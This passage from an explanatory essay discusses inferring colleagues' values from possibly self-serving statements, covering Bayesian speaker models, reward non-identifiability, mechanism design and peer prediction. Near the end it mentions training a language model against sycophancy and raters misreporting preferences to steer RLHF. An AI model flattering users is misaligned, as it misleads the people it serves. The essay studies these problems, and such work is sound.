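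A person's other values can also help to test the original report, because someone who cares about short waits should want other things that shorten them. Suppose the manager asks about text-message reminders, which bring no staff or money. Assume that, whatever their motives, colleagues who highly value short waits support reminders 80% of the time and the others 30%. If the colleague supports reminders, the probability that they highly value short waits rises from 72% to 87%. If not, it falls to 42%, and the probability that the colleague is self-interested rises from 45% to 59%.

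But a self-interested colleague may realize why the question is being asked. If all such colleagues support the reminders to seem consistent, hearing "yes" leaves the estimate at 72%. The test is therefore most useful when the speaker doesn't notice the connection, or when a consistent answer would require them to give something up. It doesn't work at all with colleagues who are mistaken about their own values, since their answers may be consistent with the values they think they have.

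### Learning moral trade-offs from other people's judgements

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose a different structure for predicting values. Where de Font-Reaulx connects outcomes by cause and effect, they connect people by their relationships. In their model, the weight that person $i$ gives to the welfare of person $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w_p\, f_p(i,j)$$

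where $f_p(i,j)$ is 1 if the two have relationship $p$ and 0 otherwise. The relationships include being family, belonging to the same group, having helped each other and simply both being people. The weights $w_p$ are the person's moral principles, and $\phi_{ij}$ is any personal feeling for $j$ that the principles don't account for. A learner who discovers that someone gives family a high weight can predict how they will treat a cousin whom the learner has never heard of.

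The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights from other people's decisions and judgements, with the same noisy choice rule as the punishment model. It also assumes that members of a group have similar principles, so it uses what it learns about one member to infer the principles of the others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups, with a learner who mostly saw the behaviour of its own family and group. After 500 to 2,000 observations, the learner knew the principles of its family and group well but was still unsure about the other group's.

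The people in these simulations made mistakes, but their judgments were always sincere. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also explicitly assume that nobody plans for the later consequences of a decision, though real people often do. If the staff of a clinic all claim in public to treat every patient alike, a learner who believes them will overestimate how much weight the group gives to impartiality. It will then make the same mistake about new members of staff before they have said or done anything. A self-serving report can therefore mislead this learner about other people, whereas it misleads de Font-Reaulx's observer about the same person's other values.

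The mistake can also change what the learner values. In the model, learners move their own principles towards those of the people they care about. A child who learns from a parent's insincere judgements would adopt principles that the parent doesn't hold.

Sincere behaviour can be ambiguous too. Someone who is kind to a few members of another group may be impartial, or may strongly favour their own group and happen to have a few friends outside it. The model can represent both explanations, using $w_p$ and $\phi_{ij}$. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that people may be confused or deceive themselves about which applies to them.

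They suggest that a learner could also use explicit statements of values. "Family comes first!" would become a constraint that the weight on family is larger than the others. A listener who doubts the speaker's motives shouldn't treat the statement as a constraint, because no later evidence could then correct a mistake. The listener should instead interpret it using a model of the speaker that allows for other motives, as when a manager says "family comes first" just before hiring a nephew.

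Some of the simulated decisions are better evidence than such statements. In one of the simplest kinds, the person decides which of two others will receive a benefit and gets nothing either way. A manager can similarly ask a colleague how they would divide a training budget between two teams they don't belong to. The colleague has no direct stake in the answer, although they may still want to look fair or expect a favour from one of the teams.

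## Checking what the evidence cannot settle

A posterior over values and motives can mislead in two ways, even if the manager calculates it correctly. First, two explanations may predict exactly the same statements, so further listening can't distinguish them. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Second, the speaker model may not match how the colleague actually speaks, which statisticians call misspecification. The manager can then grow steadily more confident of something false.

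### Why any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function is what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into a policy $\pi$, which is what the person does in every possible situation, so the planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy has to find a pair for which $p(R) = \pi$.

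Every reward function is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces $\pi$. This is true even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the truth is that the colleague cares about patients and plans rather badly. The following explanations fit the colleague's behaviour equally well:

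- The colleague wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- At every moment, the colleague wants to do exactly what they then do, and succeeds.
- At every moment, the colleague wants to avoid doing exactly what they then do, and fails.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Any pair that fits must already contain one, because running the planner on the reward function generates the behaviour, so these explanations are about as short as possible. The true one is probably longer, because it has to specify the colleague's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

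We can also reverse both halves of the true explanation. In the reversed version, the colleague wants the opposite of what the real colleague wants, and plans so badly that they always get the opposite of what they want. The reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so we can't use simplicity to decide even whether the colleague wants patients to do well or badly.

Some of this depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair is very short. The claim that the true pair is longer is also a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. The reversal is harder to avoid, because it requires only a language in which it is easy to add a minus sign.

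### A sincere colleague and a perfect actor

A speaker's motive corresponds to the planner. We can apply the speaker model, with $\beta_S = 1$ and no benevolence, to colleagues who describe their own values. A devoted colleague gains nothing from being believed but has an honesty penalty of 2. An indifferent colleague has no honesty penalty but gains 2 if the manager believes that the project matters "greatly" rather than "somewhat". Both say "greatly" 88% of the time.

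Any sincere speaker has a double like this. If the sincere speaker makes statement $u$ with probability $P(u)$, let the double have no benevolence and no honesty penalty, and let their gain from saying $u$ be

$$G(u) = \frac{1}{\beta_S}\ln P(u)$$

If we put this gain into the speaker model, we get back $P(u)$ for every statement, even silence. The double is an actor who gains by talking exactly as a sincere person would, including the hesitations.

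Bayes' rule then leaves the odds between the two where they started. If the manager thought sincerity was three times as likely as acting, they will still think so after a thousand statements. The main example comes close to this. If self-interested colleagues say "high" 90% of the time instead of 95%, they talk just like candid colleagues with a high value, and the manager's estimate of a high value never rises above 77%, however often the colleague says it. (In a babbling equilibrium every speaker is everyone else's double.)

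Asking at more meetings won't help, nor will asking whether the colleague really means it. Related questions, such as the one about text-message reminders, don't help either if the actor knows what a devoted person would answer.

The manager needs to observe the colleague in a situation that changes what an actor gains by seeming devoted, but not whether the colleague is devoted. In a survey that the colleague believes to be anonymous, the actor gains nothing and says "greatly" half the time, while the devoted colleague still says it 88% of the time. An answer of "greatly" then multiplies the odds of devotion by 1.8, and "somewhat" divides them by 4.2. If enthusiasts had to take on extra shifts, so that an indifferent colleague would lose 2 by seeming devoted, "greatly" would multiply the odds by 7.4.

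These two tests work only because the manager has assumed something about what actors want. An actor who wants everyone, including themselves, to believe they are devoted would pass both. If the manager puts no limits on possible motives, there will always be another actor who would behave the same way for different reasons.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who learn by trial and error. Suppose a receptionist tries two booking systems that work well on 80% and 40% of days, but notices only half of the good days. The receptionist learns as if the systems worked well on 40% and 20% of days. Someone who sees only which system the receptionist uses each day can only guess whether the receptionist is missing good days or learning accurately about two worse systems.

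Intervening sometimes helps. If the observer makes the chosen system fail many times in a row, an accurate learner gives up on it, but a learner with confirmation bias explains away the failures of a system they already trust and keeps using it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures distinguishes the two learners as reliably as the observer likes, provided the learner trusted the system enough to begin with. But the same run doesn't help identify the receptionist who overlooks good days, because that receptionist notices failures as well as anyone. It is still an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

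One can also look at how the person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice ran on a program, it would show whether she looked at the cards or at Bob. But someone reading it would still have to know that the variable labelled "cards" represents cards.

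### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that observation can't supply, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The mild assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want rules out the reversed explanation. Another mild assumption is that regret is evidence of what people want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. If we looked only at this person's choices, we would conclude that they love smoking. Once we count their regret as evidence too, the smoking looks like a mistake.

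Regret is much less useful for detecting motives because people usually express it in words, and a listener who took all of it at face value would again be a literal listener. A colleague who tells a manager "I wish I'd spent more time on the appointment system" may mean it, or may be saying it because the manager is about to hand out money.

Evans and colleagues instead assume particular kinds of error, namely false beliefs and temptation. Their model represents temptation by dividing a reward at delay $d$ by $1 + kd$, so that sooner rewards count for more. They gave the model data on someone who ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a detour to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

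Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% chose the café. Evans and colleagues present this as support for the model, but 50 people could easily produce that figure by guessing. In another of their experiments, people variously explained a single trip by saying that the person had preferred one shop to another, had not known that a shop was open or closed, or had given in to temptation. The model also spread its probability over these explanations, which seems right when the evidence is one trip.

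The observer can also start with settings where the values are known. Rawat and Rust give the example of a server in a game who gets 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, so the server's choices can reveal their beliefs. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's biases from such cases and then use them to infer unknown rewards. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around a grid. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and half also had some randomness in their choices.

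| How the program modelled the person | Share of the possible reward it then earned |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67% |
| Assumed noisy but unbiased choices | 80% |
| Learned the biases from 7,000 cases with known rewards | 90% |
| Started from perfect choices, then adjusted to fit the behaviour | 86% |

Learning the biases helped on average. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because the neural network was a poor planner. When the simulated person chose perfectly, an exact planner scored 98% and the network trained on known rewards scored 87%. But when the person's choices were noisy, the exact planner scored only 9% and the network scored 91%.

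In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner. They train a program on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that, with enough data, this does as well as any method could, even for gestures and clumsy attempts, as long as people behave the same way in training and in use.

A clinic manager could do something similar with records of what earlier leads said and what they turned out to care about. But leads who learn how the manager interprets them will change what they say, which breaks the condition. If a colleague knows that the manager already knows the truth, they gain nothing by lying, so the case measures how carefully they speak, not how candid they are. The useful cases are those in which the manager learned the truth only later.

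### Ambiguities that don't affect the decision

The manager doesn't always need to break the tie. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions produce the same data, for many kinds of data. Write $f(R)$ for the data that reward function $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ for the decision it would lead to. The ambiguity is harmless if

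$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

so that any two reward functions that the data can't separate lead to the same decision.

For example, suppose one colleague gets 10 from launching the appointment system. Another gets 5 from starting the pilot and 5 more from the launch, but loses 5 if the clinic abandons the pilot. As long as every pilot ends in a launch or is abandoned, both total 10 after a launch and 0 otherwise, so they will make the same choices. The difference between their rewards is an example of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step. Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the step, $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each situation (0 for final ones), and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The manager cannot learn $\Phi$ from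 any choice and does not need to know it.

Other ambiguities are harmless only while circumstances stay the same. Suppose that half of all budgets have led to a working system and the other half have paid only for extra staff. A colleague's eagerness for the budget then reveals only the average of how much they value each outcome. If the average is 5.5, the colleague may value the system at 10 and the staff at 1, or the other way round. This doesn't matter if the manager is deciding whether the colleague would want the same gamble again. But if a new supplier guarantees a working system, the budget could be worth 10 or 1 to the colleague, and the manager can't tell which from the old data.

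Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. A reward function that fits the old data perfectly may imply almost anything in a new setting where actions have different consequences. They also show that combining two kinds of data narrows the possibilities whenever each kind rules out something the other leaves open.

The same test applies to the sincere colleague and the actor. An actor who wants to seem devoted may do just as well at work the manager will see. But if the job involves checking the waiting list on evenings when nobody is around, the manager needs to know which of the two they are hiring.

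Noisy choices can reveal more than consistent ones. Suppose someone chooses evening opening over new chairs 88% of the time and over text reminders 73% of the time. Under the noisy choice rule, the first gap in value is twice as large as the second. If they always chose evening opening, we would learn only that they valued it most. Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

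### When the speaker model is wrong

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied errors in the rationality parameter $\beta$. They simulated people who gave a robot demonstrations, compared routes for it or told it when to stop, and had the robot choose between 1,000 candidate reward functions. In one condition, the robot assumed that $\beta$ was 1. In another, it first estimated $\beta$ by giving each person four known reward functions and asking for five pieces of feedback on each, then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown one.

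When people's choices were very noisy, the robot that estimated $\beta$ did much better than the one that assumed a value for it, and about as well as one that knew the true value. Assuming too low a value did much less harm than assuming one that was too high, and Ghosal and colleagues explain why. If a person always chooses the best option, the true reward function fits their choices as well as any other does, whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability that the robot's model assigns to that mistake under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

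The clinic has the same asymmetry. Suppose colleagues are honest but careless, so that devoted colleagues say "greatly" 73% of the time and indifferent ones 27% ($\beta_S = 1$, with an honesty penalty of 1 and no stake). A manager who starts from even odds and hears "greatly" should be 73% sure the colleague is devoted. The last column gives the average squared gap between the manager's probability and the truth. A manager who ignored the statement would score 0.25.

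| Assumed $\beta_S$ | Probability of devotion after "greatly" | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 58% | 0.219 |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | 0.197 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.246 |

Tripling $\beta_S$ wipes out nearly all the benefit of listening, while dividing it by three leaves more than half.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side when setting $\beta_S$. This is good advice for careless speakers, but when the speaker has a motive to exaggerate, it only delays the error, because repetition doesn't cancel out the exaggeration. Even with $\beta_S$ set to 1/3, a manager who assumed the speaker was honest would be 97% sure of the claim after hearing "greatly" ten times.

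Their own results support this. Estimating $\beta$ helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, but it didn't help when they were over-optimistic, because no value of $\beta$ made the noisy choice rule reproduce over-optimistic choices. In a study with seven real people, estimating $\beta$ improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, which the researchers had made awkward to give, but made no difference for comparisons, which people found easy. Seven people are too few to say much about how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

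*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that an error in $\beta$ does no harm when data are unlimited. An observer who knows exactly how often a person makes each choice will infer the right order of preferences with any positive $\beta$, and only the scale will be off. This does not contradict the point above, since Ghosal's robot had only five pieces of feedback and the manager may have only one sentence.

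Other errors are dangerous even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the method can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same is true of errors about what each action leads to.

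These are worst cases, which come from reward functions whose huge positive and negative values cancel out almost exactly, so a slight change in the odds greatly changes the average. In the example where the budget leads to a working system half the time, an error of one percentage point in that chance changes the colleague's average value by a hundredth of the difference in value between the two outcomes. If both values are between 0 and 10, this is at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid the problem, as long as the true one is still among them.

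Schwarzer and colleagues summarise an earlier result by Skalse and Abate about which errors are tolerable. With enough data, the noisy choice rule leads to the right decisions if the person chooses the best option more often than any other. For a manager who assumes that colleagues speak sincerely, the equivalent condition would be that they say what is true more often than anything else. Careless colleagues meet this condition, but indifferent colleagues who want the money don't.

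Mistakes about what a speaker believes can reverse conclusions about what they value. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids hardwood floors because it gets stuck on them. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for skipping the living room. A program that assumes the owner understands the robot will misread the rating. In the paper's experiments, methods that made this assumption sometimes inferred the opposite of what people wanted, while a method that inferred beliefs and preferences together recovered the preferences. A clinic manager could make the same mistake with a colleague who opposes opening in the evening only because they think patients won't come.

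An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan found this mistake can be catastrophic. Misjudging a person's horizon, as with the mushroom guide, is a similar error.

But a bias that the listener knows about can help. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole, with a different reward on either side of it. A rational person keeps away whichever reward is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

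### Checks for the manager

The prior on motives is the easiest thing to vary. Suppose the manager will fund the appointment system only if there is at least a 70% chance that the colleague values it highly. In the main example, the manager assumed a 70% prior on candour, and one statement of "high" gave a 72% chance. That chance drops below 70% if the prior is less than 66%, and nobody knows a colleague's candour that precisely. If the manager required only a 60% chance, the decision would be the same for any prior above 39%.

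The manager can also compare speaker models by how well each predicts what the colleague says. Suppose the colleague says "high" at 50 meetings in a row. In the original model, candid colleagues have a 10% chance of making a mistake at each meeting, independent of earlier meetings, and self-interested ones say "high" 95% of the time. The table compares this model with two variants.

| Speaker model | Probability of 50 "high"s in a row | Resulting probability of a high value |
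|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5% | 54% |
| Candid colleagues who are mistaken make the same mistake every week | 37% | 88% |
| Self-interested colleagues always say "high" | 30% | 50% |

The original model predicts the run so badly that the manager should drop it. The two variants predict it about equally well, and both give more than a 99% chance of another "high" next week, but they lead to completely different conclusions about what the colleague values. The manager would need a different kind of evidence to choose between them.

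It is good practice to fit the model to some of the statements and test how well it predicts the rest. This can expose a bad model, but passing is weak evidence that the model has the person's values right. Shah and colleagues tried a program that learned rewards and biases together without first assuming that people choose well. For simulated people who chose perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves on new maps, more than any other method, but it then earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. The version that started by assuming people choose well predicted 64% of moves and earned 88% of the possible reward.

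The statements that the manager sets aside should also resemble the ones that matter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers train AI systems on people's preferences, notes that a reward model can fit the existing data well and still be unreliable for the kinds of output that optimisation then steers the system towards. In the clinic, a speaker model that predicts lunchtime conversation perfectly may fail once the manager announces a budget.

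Simulation can show how much damage a particular mistake would do. The manager invents colleagues who follow one speaker model, then interprets their statements using another. *MAVRL* (2026) describes such tests of a program that learns from several types of feedback. In one, the program assumed a $\beta$ of 5 for people whose actual $\beta$ was 0.01, which makes their choices close to random. The manager could simulate a team of self-interested colleagues and see how many would get the money from someone who assumed they were candid.

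The clearest warning sign is a posterior that becomes more certain while the model's predictions fail. In the example of the honest but careless colleagues, suppose a manager has tripled $\beta_S$ and so expects devoted colleagues to say "greatly" 95% of the time. Over ten separate conversations, a colleague says "greatly" seven times and "somewhat" three times. The manager is now more than 99.99% sure of devotion, when the correct figure is 98%. But under the manager's model, a devoted colleague would say "somewhat" three or more times in ten only 1% of the time, and an indifferent one would almost never say "greatly" seven times. The answers are unlikely under both hypotheses, and the posterior favors devotion only because they are less unlikely under it. The manager should revise the speaker model before asking an eleventh time, because another "greatly" would multiply the odds by 20 again.

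## Getting statements that are worth more as evidence

After one statement of "high" in the main example, the manager puts the probability of a high value at 72% and of self-interest at 45%. The manager can ask a different question next, and can work out beforehand how much each possible question is likely to help.

### Choosing the next question

Uncertainty has a standard measure, entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. A 72% chance of a high value leaves 0.85 bits. For each question $q$, the manager computes the posterior that each possible answer would produce, and averages the entropy that would remain. The expected drop is the question's expected information gain. For answer $u$ and reward function $r$, it equals

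$$I(r;u \mid q) = H[u \mid q] - \sum_r P(r)\,H[u \mid q, r]$$

The first term is the manager's uncertainty about what the colleague will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the manager knew the colleague's values. Without the second term, the formula would give high scores to questions with unpredictable answers, such as whether the colleague prefers meetings on Mondays or Tuesdays.

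*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) applied this formula to written reward functions. In its example, a designer writes a reward function for a program that buys flights, but forgets to penalise overnight ones. On her test list, the program picks the \$7 non-stop flight she wants, so she stops testing. The program later buys an overnight flight. Inverse reward design can't recover the missing penalty, because her function shows only which flight on the test list is best. The active version asks her to choose between two ready-made functions, one that would pick a \$6 overnight flight and one that would pick an \$8 daytime flight. Her choice of the second shows that she minds flying overnight, even though neither flight is the best on the list.

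Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on simulated flight purchases and on a grid that a robot had to navigate. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen ones with few options led to better decisions than ordinary inverse reward design, although questions with many options did better at first. Choosing questions by information gain improved the results substantially. But the designers were simulated, and their answers had exactly the error rate the program assumed. The method also can't discover a penalty for lava if the test map contains no lava.

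### When the motive is also unknown

If the manager doesn't know the motive, the probability of each answer has to average over it, as in the vigilance model. This can change which question is best. Suppose the manager is considering three:

- Ask again how much the appointment system matters.
- Ask whether the trial run had any problems. The manager has already seen the complaints, but the colleague doesn't know this. Candid colleagues admit the problems 90% of the time and self-interested ones 20%, whatever they think of the system.
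- Offer to fund the system without the two extra staff, and act on the answer. Colleagues who value the system highly accept 90% of the time and the others 20%, whatever their motive.

| Question | Bits about the value | Bits about the motive | Bits about the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Ask about known problems | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Offer the system without the staff | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

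Asking about known problems does much more to reveal the colleague's motive than repeating the original question. If the colleague admits the problems, the probability of self-interest falls from 45% to 15%, and if not, it rises to 87%. A second answer of "high" to the original question raises it only from 45% to 49%.

If the manager has to decide about the budget today, the offer is better, because acceptance raises the probability of a high value to 92% and refusal lowers it to 24%. Asking about the problems gives the most information about the pair, which makes more sense if the manager will have to rely on the same colleague's word for years.

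If the manager would fund the system only at 80% or above, asking again is pointless, because even another "high" would bring the estimate to just 75%.

A good question also keeps the speaker's stake the same whatever they answer. Suppose a travel agent designs the flight program for a customer and earns more commission on expensive flights. If the agent chooses the \$8 daytime flight over the \$6 overnight one, the commission might be the reason. Asking the agent to choose between a daytime and an overnight flight at the same price removes this explanation, but the answer no longer shows how much the customer would pay to avoid flying overnight.

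### A rule that makes exaggeration expensive

The manager can also change what people gain from their answers. Economists call a decision rule strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

*A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) explains such a rule, which Edward Clarke discovered and economists now call the pivotal mechanism. Each person states, in money, how much more one option is worth to them than the other. The rule adds up the statements and chooses the option with the higher total. It then charges anyone whose statement changed the outcome the net loss to everyone else from that change, calculated from the other people's statements.

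Suppose three project leads have to choose between the appointment system (X) and new phones (Y). In thousands of dollars, they value X over Y at +5, −3 and −1. The total is +1, so the rule chooses X. Without the first lead, the total would be −4 and the rule would choose Y, so the first lead pays $4,000. The other two pay nothing, because removing either one would not change the choice.

The next table shows what the first lead gains or loses, compared with getting Y for free, if the others' statements stay the same.

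| True value | Claim | Outcome | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +5 | X | 4 | +1 |
| +5 | +10 | X | 4 | +1 |
| +5 | +3 | Y | 0 | 0 |
| +3 | +3 | Y | 0 | 0 |
| +3 | +5 | X | 4 | −1 |

A lead whose true value is +3 therefore loses 1 by claiming +5. The charge depends only on what the others say, so the lead effectively faces a fixed price of 4 for switching the outcome to X. If the lead reports honestly, the outcome switches exactly when X is worth more than 4 to them.

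The rule requires real transfers of money, and the money can't go back to the voters. If the second lead received part of the first lead's charge, they could claim −3.9 instead of −3. X would still win, but the charge would rise to 4.9, and so would their share of it. Tideman and Tullock therefore say the money must be wasted or given to outsiders, though they think sharing it among the voters would do little harm if there were more than about a hundred of them. The rule also can't compensate people for losing, because they would then exaggerate their losses.

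It also fails if people collude. If the second and third leads both claim −10, Y wins by 15. Y would still have won if either one had been left out, so neither pays anything. Tideman and Tullock acknowledge that coalitions can exploit the rule, as they can every other voting method they knew of.

Even when it works, the pivotal mechanism reveals how much people want an outcome but not why. The first lead's 5 may be 1 for the appointment system and 4 for the extra staff that come with it. The rule works with any number of options, so the manager could separate the two by adding the system without the extra staff as a third option. Money is also an imperfect measure of how much someone cares, since a lead with a bigger budget can afford to bid more.

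### Without money

When the manager can't charge anyone, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem severely limits which strategyproof rules are available. It covers rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win and people may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite.

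With only two possible outcomes, a majority vote is strategyproof. The theorem also doesn't rule out other strategyproof rules when the manager knows something about the form of people's preferences. Suppose three leads want the clinic to open for 2, 4 and 9 evening hours a week, and each is less happy the further the result is from their ideal. If the manager uses the average, the result is 5, and the third lead can raise it to 9 by claiming 21. The median is 4 whether the third lead says 9 or 21, but it ignores how strongly people feel.

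### Costly signals

The manager can instead make a claim credible by attaching a burden to it, such as the extra shifts mentioned earlier. This works only if the burden is heavier for people who make the claim falsely.

Suppose the budget is worth 10 to any lead, and an evening of unpaid work on the project is a burden of 1 to a devoted lead and 3 to an indifferent one. If the manager requires four evenings, the devoted lead still comes out 6 ahead, while the indifferent lead would end up 2 behind. In general, a requirement separates the two if its burden is less than the value of the budget for the devoted lead and greater for the indifferent one.

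If giving up an evening is equally hard for both leads, no number of evenings will separate them. The test can even select the wrong people, since an indifferent lead with nothing to do after work may not mind giving up evenings, while a devoted lead with small children may find it very hard. The manager also has to ask for more when the prize is larger. If the budget were worth 13, four evenings would no longer deter the indifferent lead, and the manager would need to ask for five. Honest people have to give up these evenings too, so it helps if the work is useful.

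### Answers that nobody can check

The manager can sometimes reward honest answers without learning the truth, by scoring each person's answer against other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces one such method, peer prediction, to Miller and colleagues (2005) and another, the Bayesian truth serum, to Prelec (2004).

Suppose the manager asks a large staff whether they want the clinic to open in the evening. Everyone believes it is equally likely that 80% or 40% of the staff want this. People who want it take their own opinion as a sign that the figure is 80%, so they expect 67% of the others to want it too. People who don't want it expect 50% of the others to want it.

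Peer prediction turns each answer into a forecast of what a randomly chosen colleague will say. "Yes" becomes a forecast that the colleague has a 67% chance of saying "yes", and "no" becomes a forecast of 50%. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the colleague's actual answer. If the others are honest, someone who wants evening opening can expect −0.64 from saying "yes" and −0.69 from saying "no". Someone who doesn't can expect −0.75 from "yes" and −0.69 from "no", so honesty gives the higher expected score in both cases. Paying people to agree with each other would be worse, because people who thought they were in a minority would often do better by giving the majority's answer.

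To calculate those forecasts, the manager has to know what the staff believe about each other. The Bayesian truth serum avoids this by asking each person to predict the others' answers as well as giving their own. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) sets out the method. Write $\bar{x}_k$ for the share of people who give answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ for the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_k$ for one person's own prediction. A person who gives answer $k$ scores

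$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

The second part rewards accurate predictions, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This favours honesty because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than those who don't, and so expect the group as a whole to underestimate it. In the evening-opening example, the expected values of the first part are:

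| Person's real opinion | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Wants evening opening | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Doesn't want it | −0.19 | 0.11 |

The truth serum assumes that the group is large, that its members start from the same beliefs about each other, and that everyone else answers honestly. If the whole staff swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, they would all earn the same scores as before.

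The score also has to matter more to people than what the manager does with the answers. Someone who wants evening opening loses 0.33 points by saying "no". If a point is worth \$10, that loss won't stop anyone who expects to gain \$50 from seeming opposed. So these methods suit anonymous surveys better than meetings about who gets the budget.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy* uses the truth serum's score as the reward for training a language model, to discourage it from telling people what they want to hear.

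### Raters who want to steer an AI model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward function to the comparisons, and train the model to score well on it. The raters may disagree about what a good answer is, and since they all influence the same model, each has a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

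*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that we adapt here to a chatbot. One rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about friendliness. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, and answer B scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both raters are honest, a program that maximises their total reported reward picks A, which is worth 1/2 to each. But if the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like accuracy, the two raters' weights on friendliness cancel out. The program then picks B, which gives the first rater 3/4 and the second nothing.

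The damage can be much larger. In another of their examples, one rater claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but happens to go with the answer this rater slightly prefers. The program picks that answer, and the average reward falls almost to zero.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the reward lost by preventing this. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method must in the worst case fall short of the best possible average reward by at least $(k-1)/k$, on a scale where the best is about 1. With ten raters, it may achieve only a tenth of what is possible, and more data doesn't help. The proof turns elections into rating problems, so any strategyproof training method would yield a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out nearly all such rules except dictatorship, and the dictator's favourite answer may be useless to the other raters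 even when another answer would have pleased everyone. An extension of the theorem covers methods that use chance.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get round this by restricting the problem. They assume that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently, so that, for example, being friendlier never requires being less accurate. Their method then has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights on the features from that rater's comparisons.
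2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights within the margins.
4. Choose the behaviour whose worst reward across these medians is highest.

If the weights that raters report were known exactly, honesty would be the best policy, for the same reason as with the evening hours. When the weights are estimated, a rater can gain a little by lying, but at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons from each rater.

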